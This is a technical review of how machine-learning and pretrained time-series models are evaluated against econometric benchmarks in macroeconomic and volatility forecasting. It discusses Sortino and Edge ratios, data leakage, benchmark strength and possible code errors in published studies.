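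### Gains over a benchmark as risky returns

A model can beat the benchmark on average but do worse for long periods. Goulet Coulombe proposes treating each loss difference $d_t$ as the return on switching from the benchmark to the new model, and applying measures that investors use to compare funds. One such measure, the Sharpe ratio, is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. If the gains are uncorrelated over time, multiplying this ratio by $\sqrt T$ gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

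The Sharpe ratio counts unusually large gains as risk. The Sortino ratio counts only the periods in which the new model loses to the benchmark:

$$\text{Sortino}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t\min(d_t,0)^2}}.$$

Suppose model A's gains over four quarters are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and model B's are 1.0, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Both average 0.1, but the Sortino ratio is 1.0 for A and 0.58 for B. The Omega ratio, total gains divided by total losses, is 3.0 for A and 1.7 for B. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall in cumulative gains from an earlier peak, is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

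Goulet Coulombe applied these measures to forecasts of US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and housing starts, one, two and four quarters ahead. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags. The competitors included the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists who can use judgement and proprietary models, and TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, pretrained on synthetic data. They also included kernel ridge regression, a penalized regression on nonlinear transformations of the inputs, and LGB+, which combines boosted trees with linear terms. The table covers 2007 to 2019, and each cell gives the relative RMSFE followed by the Sortino ratio.

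| Method | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 4 quarters | Unemployment, 1 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 0.90; 1.80 | 0.93; 1.97 | 1.07; −0.20 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.84; 2.85 | 0.94; 1.58 | 1.29; −0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.93; 0.50 | 1.00; 0.06 | 0.86; 2.84 |
| LGB+ | 0.91; 1.11 | 1.04; −0.54 | 0.67; 7.73 |
| Neural network | 0.89; 1.09 | 0.95; 0.44 | 0.94; 0.33 |
| TabPFN | 0.90; 1.18 | 0.92; 1.28 | 0.84; 1.89 |

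The neural network and the professionals forecast GDP almost equally well one quarter ahead, but the network's gains came with larger failures. For unemployment four quarters ahead, the random forest cut the mean squared error by 20 percent and the network by 18 percent, but the forest's Sortino ratio was 4.8 and the network's was 0.5. No method was reliable across all the forecasts. Kernel ridge regression, for example, was the best for GDP one quarter ahead and the worst in the table for unemployment.

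Goulet Coulombe concludes that professional forecasters are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, but the GDP results after the pandemic weaken this claim. The professionals' mean squared error was 45 percent higher than the autoregression's one quarter ahead and 73 percent higher two quarters ahead, although these figures cover only 13 quarters. For inflation, only the Hemisphere Neural Network kept a positive average gain after the pandemic. This network has separate parts for expectations, economic slack and commodity prices. Goulet Coulombe developed it himself, so an independent test would be useful.

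The ratios describe past performance and have no standard errors. LGB+'s Sortino ratio of 7.73 means that it lost very little to the benchmark in the few quarters when it did worse, but the period from 2007 to 2019 has only 51 quarters, and one bad recession could change that result. The Diebold–Mariano statistics support weaker conclusions. For GDP one quarter ahead, no method's statistic reached 1.96. For unemployment one quarter ahead, LGB+ reduced the mean squared error by 55 percent with a t-statistic of 1.86, while the random forest reduced it by 27 percent with a t-statistic of 2.53.

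Goulet Coulombe also introduces the Edge Ratio, which compares a model with its best competitor in each period. The ratio is the model's total winning margin divided by its total losing margin, multiplied by the number of competitors. For GDP one quarter ahead, a factor model was no more accurate on average than the autoregression, but its Edge Ratio of 0.85 was among the highest. It was occasionally right when every other method was wrong, which could make it valuable in a combination of forecasts.

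Goulet Coulombe gives an Edge Ratio of about one as the baseline for equally good models, but this assumes that winning and losing margins are equally large. The winner usually beats the runner-up narrowly, while many losers are far behind the winner. For eleven equally good models with independent, exponentially distributed losses, the expected margins give a ratio of 0.1. An Edge Ratio below one is therefore not evidence that a model lacks an edge, and ratios from different sets of competitors are not comparable.

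## Judging machine-learning claims in macroeconomic forecasting

Before pretrained models reached macroeconomics, economists had a fairly good idea of when machine learning improves forecasts. In *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting?* (2022), Philippe Goulet Coulombe and three coauthors separated machine learning into its components and tested each one on five US series, including industrial production, unemployment and inflation. Nonlinearity helped most, especially at long horizons and in times of high uncertainty, financial stress or falling house prices. Ordinary factor models remained the best way to handle many predictors.

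Most of the recent comparisons involve time-series foundation models, and their results are harder to interpret. A model's training data may include the test outcomes, and the people who built the model often run the test. The benchmark also varies between comparisons.

### Six pretrained models on revised US data

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, by Carriero and colleagues (revised August 2026), forecasts 120 monthly US series up to twelve months ahead. Its main test covers 1985 to 2019 and uses revised data. Carriero and colleagues conclude that three of six pretrained models (Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos) can compete with an AR(1) and forecast about as well as, or slightly worse than, a BVAR or a factor model.

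That verdict overrates TimesFM and Moirai and underrates Chronos. One month ahead, the median relative RMSFE against the AR(1) was 1.014 for TimesFM, 0.999 for the largest version of Moirai, 0.961 for Chronos and 0.983 for the BVAR. Chronos had a lower median than the BVAR at one, three, six and twelve months, and its worst result across the 120 series was also better at each horizon. The warning about unreliable forecasts applies more to other models, such as Lag-Llama, whose error on one series was more than seven times the AR(1)'s.

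Nonlinearity alone did not help. A Bayesian model that adds up 250 small regression trees had a higher median error than the AR(1) at every horizon, and a small neural network fitted to each series improved on the AR(1) by at most about 1 percent. If the pretrained models have an advantage, it probably comes from what they learned on other data, so it matters what those data contain.

Carriero and colleagues could not retrain the models whose training data contained many of the test series, so they gave the classical models a similar advantage by estimating the BVAR and the factor model on the whole sample to December 2022. Both then beat the AR(1) on almost every series and clearly outperformed Moirai and TimesFM. This shows how much estimating on the test period can improve forecasts, but it probably exaggerates the effect on a pretrained model. A BVAR with 120 variables and six lags has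 721 coefficients per equation and only 768 months of data, so it can fit the test outcomes closely even with shrinkage, whereas a pretrained model has to fit a vast number of unrelated series with the same parameters.

The newest models did better. Chronos-2, the second version of Chronos, had the lowest median error in the comparison at all four horizons. It also seems less exposed to direct leakage. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 real datasets used in pretraining, and the US macroeconomic database is not among them. One of the 23 contains 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, including macroeconomic data, so indirect leakage remains possible.

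An experiment in the same paper suggests that leakage does not explain most of Chronos-2's general accuracy. A version trained only on artificial series, which cannot contain test outcomes, beat a seasonal naive forecast by 33 percent across 100 tasks, compared with 35 percent for the version trained on both real and artificial series. Most of those tasks are not macroeconomic. Running the artificial-data version on the US series would be a simple way to test whether leakage affects the results there.

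### Combining a BVAR with a pretrained model

Carriero and colleagues also built a hybrid by fitting a BVAR, forecasting its residuals with a pretrained model and adding the two forecasts together. One month ahead, this reduced the median relative RMSFE from 0.983 for the BVAR alone to 0.973 with Moirai and 0.980 with TimesFM. It also reduced Moirai's worst result from 1.44 to 1.14. At twelve months, the median gain had almost disappeared. Chronos-2 alone had a lower median than either hybrid at every horizon.

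Their abstract attributes the hybrid's success to forecast errors that are "nearly orthogonal" at short horizons, but the correlations they report are between the models' relative RMSFEs across the 120 series, not between forecast errors. The correlation between the BVAR and TimesFM was 0.07 at one month, so the two models tended to do well on different series. The models' errors on any one series could still be almost identical from month to month, and are probably highly correlated, because both contain the same unpredictable innovation. This helps explain why combining the models improved the median by only about 1 percent.

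### How MACROCAST avoids later data

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to avoid the leakage that complicates their earlier comparison. It is a recurrent network with about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. Neither of its two training stages uses information from after the forecast origin.

The first stage of training uses about ten million artificial series. Some combine trends and seasonal cycles, while others jump suddenly, have isolated spikes or tend to return to an average that shifts between two regimes. The network adjusts its parameters to forecast the rest of each series from the first part, and so learns common patterns without any real data.

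In the second stage, Carriero and colleagues adapt the network to each monthly data vintage. They estimate several standard models on the figures available at that date and use them to simulate panels of 400 months. Each vintage produces 2,100 panels:

| Source of the panels | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged blocks of the actual data | 900 | 43% |
| Bayesian VARs | 500 | 24% |
| Single-series autoregressions | 400 | 19% |
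| Dynamic factor model | 300 | 14% |

MACROCAST learns from real history through blocks of two to eight years, which contain only data that a forecaster had at the time. In each training step, the program takes 240 consecutive months from one panel, selects at least 32 variables, shuffles their order and adds a little noise. The shuffling prevents the network from relying on a variable's position, and the noise makes it harder to memorize individual panels. The whole update for a new vintage takes less than 45 minutes.

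The design still contains some hindsight. Its designers know the history, and the standard transformations of the US data come from a later study of revised figures. This is a much weaker form of leakage than training on the outcomes, and it applies to every model in the comparison.

### Results on real-time data

Carriero and colleagues' real-time test covers 123 US series and about 300 monthly forecast origins. They compared each forecast with the figure published about six months after the target month, and left out targets from January to June 2020. The table shows median RMSFEs relative to an AR(1) for this test and for their test on revised data.

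| Model | Revised data, 1985–2019: 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Real-time data, 1999–2024: 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
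| MACROCAST | – | – | – | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

Every model that appears in both tests did worse in the second. Chronos-2's gain in three-month-ahead forecasts fell from 6.3 to 0.7 percent. Real-time data may account for part of the decline, but the periods and some of the series also differ, so the table cannot isolate the cause. Even so, a gain measured on revised, pre-pandemic data may not carry over to live forecasting.

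MACROCAST's main strength is that it rarely fails badly. One month ahead, it beat the AR(1) on 86 percent of the series, and its error exceeded the AR(1)'s by more than 10 percent on only about 1 percent of them. At twelve months, it still beat the AR(1) on about three-quarters of the series, while the BVAR's error was more than 10 percent above the AR(1)'s on roughly a quarter. The 123 results are not independent, since ten of the series measure housing starts or permits and many others are overlapping measures of employment.

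The medians also conceal large differences between important series:

| Series | Horizon | BVAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 month | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Payroll employment | 12 months | 1.042 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Industrial production | 1 month | 0.962 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Industrial production | 12 months | 1.040 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 month | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
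| Unemployment rate | 12 months | 1.046 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 month | 1.557 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 months | 1.126 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

MACROCAST's payroll forecasts are impressive at both horizons. But one month ahead, the BVAR predicted industrial production more accurately, and its error for unemployment was 15 percent smaller than MACROCAST's. A central bank that cares most about next month's unemployment would have little reason to switch from the BVAR to MACROCAST.

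### How large the gains are

A relative RMSFE of 0.971 is a 2.9 percent gain, or 5.7 percent in mean squared error. About 300 forecasts are barely enough to detect it on a single series. If the errors are normal and independent over time, and the AR(1)'s error equals the better model's error plus unrelated noise, the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic with that many forecasts is about 2.1. For a ratio of 0.995, MACROCAST's median at twelve months, it is only about 0.9, and overlapping forecast periods would reduce it further. In the actual one-sided test at the 10 percent level, MACROCAST was the only model with a significant gain on more than half of the series one month ahead. No model achieved this at three months or beyond.

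The AR(1) is also a weak benchmark for prices. The standard transformations difference the logarithm of most price series twice, so the target is the change in monthly inflation. Suppose that monthly inflation is a slowly moving trend plus noise, and that its change follows

$$\Delta\pi_t=u_t-0.7u_{t-1}.$$

The best forecast has an error variance equal to the variance of $u$. An AR(1) has an error variance 16 percent higher, because separating the trend from the noise requires averaging over many months and the AR(1) uses only one. An autoregression with twelve lags removes almost all of this excess. With 480 observations, and after allowing for estimation error, its RMSFE would be about 0.94 times that of the AR(1). In the real-time test, the median ratio for price series one month ahead was 0.962 for MACROCAST and 0.953 for Chronos-2.

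The value of 0.7 is an assumption, but Marcellino and colleagues' results, described earlier, also favour long lags for prices. A twelve-lag autoregression might therefore match or beat both foundation models on these series, and checking this would take seconds.

The choice of target also explains why the twelve-month ratios are so close to one. In the example, the change in monthly inflation a year from now is completely unpredictable, so every sensible model forecasts roughly zero. MACROCAST's median of 0.999 for prices at that horizon therefore provides almost no evidence about how well it would forecast inflation over the coming year, the forecast most users want.

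Housing series, by contrast, stay in log levels, and the AR(1) forecasts them poorly at long horizons. Chronos-2's median relative RMSFE for housing fell from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve, while MACROCAST's fell only from 0.959 to 0.921. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's wider training data may explain part of this advantage. That data could have helped because it included other slow cycles or because of leakage.

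### Whether the BVAR was at full strength

The BVAR in the real-time test is respectable, but a determined user could improve it. It has six lags and includes every available series, which means about 600 coefficients per equation in 1999, when there were fewer than 500 months of data. Marginal likelihood sets the amount of shrinkage at each vintage, which is good practice. But the comparison includes no BVAR with 3 to 20 variables, even though Bańbura and colleagues found that a 20-variable system achieved most of the gain from a much larger one.

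The prior may not suit the data, because two of its components favour unit roots. These components make sense for series in levels, but most of the series have already been differenced. Choosing the prior's tightness by marginal likelihood can loosen them, so the harm may be small. Carriero and colleagues themselves link the poor forecasts of the federal funds rate to the transformation of the data. An error 56 percent above the AR(1)'s is a clear reason to try the model in levels, as many BVAR users would have done from the start.

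The pandemic is probably a bigger problem. The scores leave out early 2020, but the estimation window still includes it, and the BVAR has a constant covariance matrix with no adjustment for extreme months. All its forecasts from the second half of 2020 onwards, close to a fifth of the total, may therefore depend heavily on a few observations. A version with rescaled pandemic months or stochastic volatility would be a much better benchmark. The AR(1) has the same weakness, but less can go wrong because it has only two coefficients.

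These flaws make the 3 percent gap between MACROCAST and the BVAR at twelve months an unreliable measure of what neural networks add. They do not show that a better BVAR would win. Chronos-2 also beat a BVAR with the same number of lags and the same type of prior in the test that ended before the pandemic.

### What the BVAR simulations contribute

BVARs generated about a quarter of MACROCAST's panels for each vintage. This is not leakage, because Carriero and colleagues estimated those BVARs on data available at the time, but it changes the meaning of a win over the BVAR. A network that trains on simulations from several models learns to forecast well when it does not know which model produced the data. Under squared error, the ideal forecast is

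$$E[y_{t+h}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\sum_m P(m\mid\mathcal F_t)\,E[y_{t+h}\mid\mathcal F_t,m],$$

where $m$ stands for one of the models. This is an average of the models' forecasts, with more weight on the ones that fit the recent history. MACROCAST forecasts the median instead of the mean, but the same weighting applies. In effect, the network approximates a combination of BVARs, factor models and autoregressions, alongside whatever it learned from the other series.

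Combining forecasts often improves accuracy without any neural network. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has 0.95 times the error variance of either one, and a relative RMSFE of 0.975. This 2.5% reduction in RMSFE is about the same as MACROCAST's gain one month ahead. A simple average of the AR(1), BVAR and factor forecasts is therefore the most important missing benchmark. If MACROCAST beat that average, the evidence that the network adds accuracy beyond what averaging achieves would be much stronger.

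The simulated BVARs also differ from the benchmark in that they have two lags and shrink the lags of other variables more strongly than a variable's own, which the benchmark's conjugate prior does not allow. Carriero and colleagues tried a prior without this restriction in their study on revised data and found broadly similar results, so the restriction is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* takes the same idea further. It estimates a structural model of the economy on an initial part of the sample, uses the model to simulate millions of panels, and mixes them with actual data. In both cases, economic models supply knowledge that a short macroeconomic sample cannot, so the network's success would be partly due to those models.

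### Crises and calm periods

MACROCAST's advantage is concentrated in recessions. Carriero and colleagues tracked its relative RMSFE over rolling twelve-month periods for five important series. The gains were clearest around the 2001 recession and especially in 2008 and 2009, when it forecast payroll employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate much more accurately than the AR(1). In the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat and sometimes did better.

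Averages over the full sample weight crises heavily because errors are larger then. If one month in ten is a crisis month, with errors four times their usual size, those months account for 64 percent of the total squared error. A model that cuts mean squared error by 10 percent in crises and raises it by 1 percent at other times then reduces the total by 6 percent, about the same as MACROCAST's median gain one month ahead, despite doing slightly worse in nine months out of ten. Many users would accept that trade, since a good forecast is most valuable in a recession. But the test contains only two recessions outside the excluded months of 2020, so it provides little evidence about performance in the next one.

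MACROCAST does not do well in every turbulent period. It forecast the federal funds rate much better than the AR(1) during the rate cuts of 2008 and 2009, but much worse during the rapid increases of 2022 and 2023. It also forecast unemployment less accurately than the AR(1) between 2022 and 2024. Carriero and colleagues interpret the gains in recessions as a sign that the network captures nonlinear behaviour. The gains could also come from information in other series, which an AR(1) cannot use. Comparing MACROCAST with a good BVAR over the same rolling periods would help distinguish between these explanations.

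The study on revised data also found that pretrained models did relatively better from 2020 to 2022, but their training data included the pandemic, so this result does not show that they adapt better to new conditions. The same caution applies to one of TimesFM's most striking results, a median relative RMSFE of 0.555 for housing twelve months ahead, which is due in large part to its forecasts of the collapse from 2007 to 2009.

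### Chronos-2 against BVARs

A May 2026 working paper by Pablo Guerron-Quintana, S. Kumar and Z. Liang compares Chronos-2 with BVARs on small, medium and large sets of US series. According to Carriero and colleagues, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. This agrees with both of their own comparisons. They also say the paper does not remove both kinds of leakage, from later outcomes and from later data revisions.

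Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on the short US sample made most of its forecasts worse. Guerron-Quintana and his coauthors attribute this to overfitting, because the model adapted to one short history and lost some of what it had learned from many others. Carriero and colleagues also found little or no benefit from fine-tuning TimesFM and Moirai. MACROCAST avoided the problem by training on thousands of simulated histories, but the paper reports no version trained without them, so their benefit is hard to measure.

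Guerron-Quintana has a professional interest in the result because he is one of the Chronos-2 model's authors. In *Chronos-2*, a set of slides on the European Central Bank's website, he also describes himself as an Amazon Scholar and a professor at Boston College. His interest doesn't justify dismissing the comparison, particularly since Carriero and colleagues, who built a competing model, also found that Chronos-2 outperformed their BVAR, but tests by people with no model of their own are still worth looking for.

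### German consumer prices

In the 2026 paper on Chronos-2, Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of the German consumer price index, such as individual groups of food products, 3 and 12 months ahead. They made forecasts once a year from 2021 to 2025 and compared Chronos-2 with three automatic single-series methods and a BVAR for each division of the index. They fitted the BVARs to monthly changes in log prices and chose the shrinkage by marginal likelihood.

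Chronos-2 did about as well as the single-series methods when it forecast each component separately. When it forecast related components together, it usually had smaller errors than AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing. This is evidence that the model can learn from related series without fitting. Ansari and colleagues call AutoETS the strongest baseline, which implies that the BVAR was weaker, but their discussion gives no separate score for it. Many German price components have strong seasonal patterns, which AutoETS models directly. A BVAR without twelve lags or seasonal terms would miss much of this seasonality.

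The reported p-value, below 0.001, greatly overstates the certainty of the result. The test treats each component in each year as an independent result, 550 in total, but energy costs and the pandemic affected many components at once. If the results for any two components in the same year have a correlation of just 0.1, the 550 contain about as much information as 46 independent ones. All five years also come from the inflation surge and its aftermath, so the test provides no evidence about a long period of stable prices.

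Data revisions are a minor concern here, because statistical offices revise consumer prices much less than output. Ansari and colleagues downloaded the data in January 2026, and their list of training datasets includes no German price index. But most of the outcomes existed before Chronos-2's first release in October 2025, and all the work took place at Amazon. They sensibly advise users with short histories of monthly or less frequent data to compare Chronos-2 with statistical baselines, which may be competitive.

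### The inflation surge of 2021

General-purpose models have been trained on little economic data. Slides from the BIS (2026) show that economics and finance made up only 0.1 percent of Moirai's training data, compared with 60 percent for energy. The slides describe adapting Moirai with macroeconomic data from 80 countries, which appears to have produced BISTRO, the BIS's own transformer. In its main published example, the BIS reports that BISTRO correctly forecast that the inflation of 2021 would persist, while standard benchmarks predicted a return to the average.

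A test on one episode cannot distinguish a good model from one that always predicts persistence. US consumer price inflation was 7.0 percent in December 2021 and 6.5 percent a year later, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 0.5 points. The AR(1) from the opening example, with a mean of 2 percent and a quarterly coefficient of 0.8, would have predicted 4.0 percent and missed by 2.5 points. But inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3.0 percent in June 2023. Over that year, the no-change forecast would have missed by 6.1 points and the AR(1) by 1.9. A convincing test of BISTRO would therefore cover the fall in inflation as well as the rise, and include a no-change forecast and a BVAR among the benchmarks.

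Leakage is also a concern. If BISTRO starts from Moirai, it inherits whatever Moirai learned from the US series in its training data, even if the BIS's own fine-tuning data ended before 2021. The BIS also both built the model and chose the example, but *Introducing BISTRO* points to ready-made scripts that let users forecast their own data, which makes independent tests easy.

Leakage is most obvious in chatbots and other models trained on text. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici asked PaLM, a Google language model, to forecast inflation as if it were writing at various dates between 2019 and 2023. Its mean squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. But PaLM's training data included text written after many of those dates, and telling the model to ignore later information does not remove it from the parameters. Faria-e-Castro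 and Leibovici therefore called the forecasts in-sample. They also compared PaLM with economists, not with a VAR, so even without leakage the result would not have shown whether a simple statistical model could do as well.

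## Judging machine-learning claims in volatility forecasting

In 2005 Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde published *A forecast comparison of volatility models: does anything beat a GARCH(1,1)?* They used 330 ARCH-type models to forecast the next day's variance of the Deutschmark–dollar exchange rate and of IBM's shares, over about a year each. They compared the forecasts with realized variance, using tests that allow for the number of models tried.

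"A Forecast Comparison of Volatility Models: Does Anything Beat a GARCH(1,1)?" found no evidence that any other model outperformed GARCH(1,1) for the exchange rate. For IBM shares, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models with a leverage effect. That effect is common in shares but less so in exchange rates, so the extra complexity helped where it matched a feature of the data. A year of forecasts is too short to rule out small gains for the exchange rate, and White's reality check was too weak to separate good models from bad ones.

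All 330 models were fitted to daily returns alone. Where intraday prices exist, HAR has largely replaced GARCH(1,1) as the standard benchmark, so most recent claims for machine learning are that it beats HAR.

### Gains on 29 Dow Jones shares

Christensen and colleagues make one of the strongest claims. They forecast the realized variance of 29 Dow Jones shares using data from 2001 to 2017 and tested the forecasts on the last 847 days, starting around August 2014. They re-estimated HAR on a rolling window of about 13 years but fitted the neural networks only once, which should favour HAR. They mostly used default settings for the machine-learning models.

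One set of forecasts used only HAR's daily, weekly and monthly averages. The other added nine predictors, including each share's implied volatility (the volatility that its option prices imply), earnings announcements, the VIX and an index of business conditions. The table shows mean squared errors relative to those of the plain HAR, averaged over the shares. Each network forecast is an average of ten fits.

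| Model | HAR's lags only: 1 day | 1 week | 1 month | With nine more predictors: 1 day | 1 week | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear HAR with the same inputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 1.037 | 1.290 |
| HAR in logarithms | 0.995 | 1.091 | 1.052 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Random forest | 1.020 | 0.959 | 1.019 | 0.901 | 0.796 | 0.604 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.786 |
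| Network, three hidden layers | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.990 | 1.011 | 1.068 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.964 |

When the models use only HAR's lags, the gains are modest and vary by network. As the forecast horizon lengthens from one day to one month, the three-layer network's advantage doubles and the two-layer network's stays the same, while the four-layer network does worse than HAR at the longer horizons. The evidence that machine learning helps more at longer horizons is much stronger when the models receive the extra predictors.

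Most of the one-day gain comes from a simple transformation. Taking logarithms and adding the same predictors cuts HAR's error by 10 percent, and the two-layer network's error is only 1.7 percent below that model's. At one month, the forest forecasts much better than every HAR model, but 847 days contain only 38 non-overlapping 22-day periods, and shocks to the whole market affect all 29 shares at once.

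Christensen and colleagues attribute the gains at long horizons to long memory, because the fitted values of the forest and the network stay autocorrelated for longer than HAR's. The table suggests another explanation for the forest. With only the lags, it was 2 percent worse than HAR at one month, so its 40 percent gain came from the other predictors. Several of these move slowly and would by themselves make the fitted values more persistent.

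### No consistent gain on the S&P 500

Kilic (2026), in *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. He forecast the S&P 500's realized volatility, the square root of realized variance, from 2006 to 2025. He re-estimated the models every year, using either all data since 1996 or only the latest ten years. The econometric models included HAR, ARFIMA and HAR models with regimes. The machine-learning models included a feed-forward network, several recurrent networks and boosted trees fitted with XGBoost.

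The paper revises one from 2025, in which Kilic tested one-day forecasts from 2006 to 2023 and concluded that threshold and smooth-transition HAR models were best. The revision favours Markov switching at one day and ARFIMA at 22 days. The table shows mean squared errors relative to HAR's in both versions, for forecasts that use only past volatility and a training sample that grows each year.

| Model | 2025 version, 1 day | 2026 version, 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
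|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold HAR | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Smooth-transition HAR | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Markov-switching HAR | 1.19 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| ARFIMA | 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| XGBoost | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

The smooth-transition model's 0.99 in the first column is a recalculation. The 2025 paper reports a full-period error of 0.045 for this model and 0.064 for HAR, which would make the model's error 30 percent lower. But the model's 18 yearly errors average 0.064, almost the same as HAR's. With that correction, the model that did best in the first version was about as accurate as HAR in both versions.

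The revision also covers 40 US shares with data from 2015 to 2025. One day ahead, with a five-year rolling window, the best machine-learning model had a lower mean squared error than HAR on nine shares, but only one difference was significant. At 22 days, it had a lower mean squared error on 18 shares, three of them significantly. Under absolute error at 22 days, machine learning beat HAR on 27 shares, seven of them significantly. Kilic also compared the best machine-learning model with the best econometric model for each share. The machine-learning model did not have a lower average loss on any share, at any horizon or under any of three loss functions.

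### Two results that need replication

ARFIMA's errors in the revision do not look like those of a genuine forecast, which should become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. Its mean squared error is 0.104 at one, five and 22 days, while HAR's rises from 0.093 to 0.246. With $d=0.4$ and no moving-average term, ARFIMA's error variance should be 32 percent higher at five days than at one day, and 52 percent higher at 22 days. In a robustness check on the logarithm of volatility, ARFIMA's error one day ahead is twice its error 22 days ahead.

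Forecasting only one day ahead at every horizon would produce the constant errors. This could happen if a program shifts the series by $h$ days and then forecasts its next value, because the latest input would come from the day before the outcome. For a 22-day forecast, that day is 21 days after the forecast origin. Kilic states that every forecast uses only information available at the origin, so settling the question requires checking the code.

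The Markov-switching result raises a similar concern. The model explains volatility on day $t+h$ with data from day $t$, and weights its two regimes by their probabilities. The usual algorithm updates these probabilities with each observed outcome. A forecast has to use the probabilities from before the update, because the updated ones already depend on the outcome being predicted.

The earlier two-regime example shows how much it matters whether the regime probabilities use the outcome being forecast. The calm regime implies a volatility of 1 percent, the turbulent one 2.5 percent, and the probability of turbulence is 0.3, so the correct forecast is 1.45 percent. Suppose the outcome is 2.5 percent and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points in both regimes. Updating with this outcome raises the probability of turbulence to 0.975 and the "forecast" to 2.46 percent. Kilic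 says that his probabilities use data only up to the forecast date. But his model cuts HAR's one-day error by 45 percent using the same three averages as the networks, and the 2025 version of the model was 19 percent worse than HAR.

The two versions use different data suppliers and sample periods, and the revision lets the error variance change with the regime. It also restricts which coefficients can switch, but Kilic reports that removing this restriction barely changes the forecasts. None of these changes obviously explains so large a reversal. The revision's rankings hold across estimation windows, loss functions and shares, but those checks would not detect an error in code they all use.

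The rankings of the more elaborate econometric models are therefore unstable, even in one author's work on one index. The finding that machine learning forecasts less accurately than the wider econometric set depends almost entirely on these two models and needs independent replication. The comparison with plain HAR is more secure because the networks and boosted trees offered no consistent gain over it on this index in either version.

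### Why the studies disagree about HAR

The test period is a more likely explanation than the wider set of benchmarks for the disagreement between Christensen and colleagues and Kilic. The benchmarks cannot explain it, because the two studies reach different conclusions about the same plain HAR. Christensen and colleagues trained their models on data that included the 2008 crisis and tested them in mostly calm years. Kilic's test period includes 2008, so his models had to forecast the crisis after training only on earlier years.

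Machine-learning models can fail badly when volatility exceeds anything in their training data. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can never forecast more than the highest value in that data. A neural network may also respond too weakly to inputs outside the training range. HAR extrapolates linearly, so its forecast may be inaccurate but still rises when volatility reaches a new high.

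The yearly results in Kilic's 2025 version support this explanation. In 2008, the mean squared error of a GRU, another recurrent network, was 73 percent higher than HAR's. In 2020, when the GRU's training data included 2008, its error was only 3 percent higher. All six machine-learning models were further behind HAR in 2008 than in 2020.

The revision provides a second test, because its ten-year window leaves 2008 out of the training data for 2020. From February to April 2020, XGBoost's one-day error was 89 percent higher than HAR's, and the LSTM's was 71 percent higher. From June 2021 to December 2024, when the training data included the pandemic, the LSTM's error was 10 percent lower than HAR's at both one and five days. These gains at least match those of the three-layer network on the Dow Jones shares. The 40-share test has the same weakness, since its first models were trained on data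 from 2015 to 2019 and then used to forecast during the pandemic.

At longer horizons, the definition of the target also affects how large an improvement looks. Christensen and colleagues forecast the average variance over the coming week or month, while Kilic forecasts volatility on only the last day of that period. Suppose a better model cuts the avoidable part of the mean squared error from 1.0 to 0.7, and independent daily noise adds 1.0. For a single day, the total falls from 2.0 to 1.7, or 15 percent. Averaging over 22 days reduces the noise to 0.045, so the same improvement lowers the total from 1.045 to 0.745, or 29 percent.

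The studies also used different extra predictors. Christensen and colleagues had each share's implied volatility and earnings dates. Kilic used changes in each share's trading volume and number of trades, along with market-wide measures such as the VIX. Options on a share reflect what investors expect from that company, so implied volatility could explain part of the random forest's large gain at one month. Running Kilic's models with each share's implied volatility would test this directly.

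Adding predictors can also weaken the benchmark. On the S&P 500, with a growing training sample, Kilic's extra predictors raised HAR's mean squared error at 22 days from 0.246 to 0.384. A GRU with the same predictors had an error of 0.270, which was 30 percent lower than the overfitted HAR's but 10 percent higher than the plain HAR's. On the Dow Jones shares, the extra predictors also raised the linear model's one-month error by 29 percent. A comparison should therefore include HAR with and without the new predictors, and a regularized version.

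### Evidence from better-fitted HAR models

Audrino and Chassot's study of 1,445 US shares supports the view that how HAR is fitted matters. They compared HAR with the LASSO, random forests, boosted trees and feed-forward networks on data from 2015 to 2023. According to Kilic's summary, none of these, even with extensive tuning, beat a HAR with a well-chosen window and frequent re-estimation.

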